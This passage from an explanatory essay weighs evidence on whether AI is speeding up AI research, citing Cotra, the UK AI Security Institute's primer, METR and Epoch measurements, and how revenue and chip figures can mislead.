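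Cotra's main warning is about the middle column. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, because that depends on r staying above 1, and a single change of pace doesn't show that it will.

AI could still be getting better at research even if progress stays at twice its old pace. Progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so holding a faster pace takes more and more help. Suppose, leaving experiments aside, that the old pace required research labour to double every year, which the company managed by hiring. The new pace requires it to double every six months, or quadruple every year. If hiring still supplies one doubling a year, AI has to supply the other. If AI made each researcher ten times faster at the start, it would have to make them twenty times faster after one year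 and forty times faster after two to maintain the doubled pace.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached no verdict either in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November. The primer describes the same feedback loop, notes that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and gives reasons to expect progress to slow down as well as to speed up. AISI's main worry is that AI could improve faster than anyone can measure its abilities or develop safeguards for it, which could happen in any of the three columns if progress is fast enough.

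The most obvious way to tell them apart is to measure the pace of progress in successive years, on tests that models can't yet finish. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that research-related abilities are getting harder to measure, so this will need new and much longer tests. If Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2027 as it used to make in four years, it would be hard to call that a single step.

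The measurements would have to come from the same company each time, because industry totals can speed up when no company does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased, even with both companies growing at their usual rates. Records on Epoch's index could similarly start to rise faster if a company that had always improved quickly overtook one that improved slowly.

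The pace of progress also has to be compared with how much AI has sped up the researchers. If AI's help doubled and the pace stayed the same, returns would be falling about as fast as AI was improving. If the pace rose too, returns would be falling more slowly, if at all. This comparison needs proper trials of how much AI speeds up research, since staff surveys aren't reliable enough. It also needs separate figures for the chips that researchers use in experiments. Without them, a company that is progressing faster because it bought more chips looks the same as one whose AI is improving itself.

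If training and testing each new model still takes several months, any further acceleration will soon have to come from bigger gains per generation.

Anthropic probably has most of these figures already. METR's list of what it saw but couldn't publish includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and the company's forecasts.
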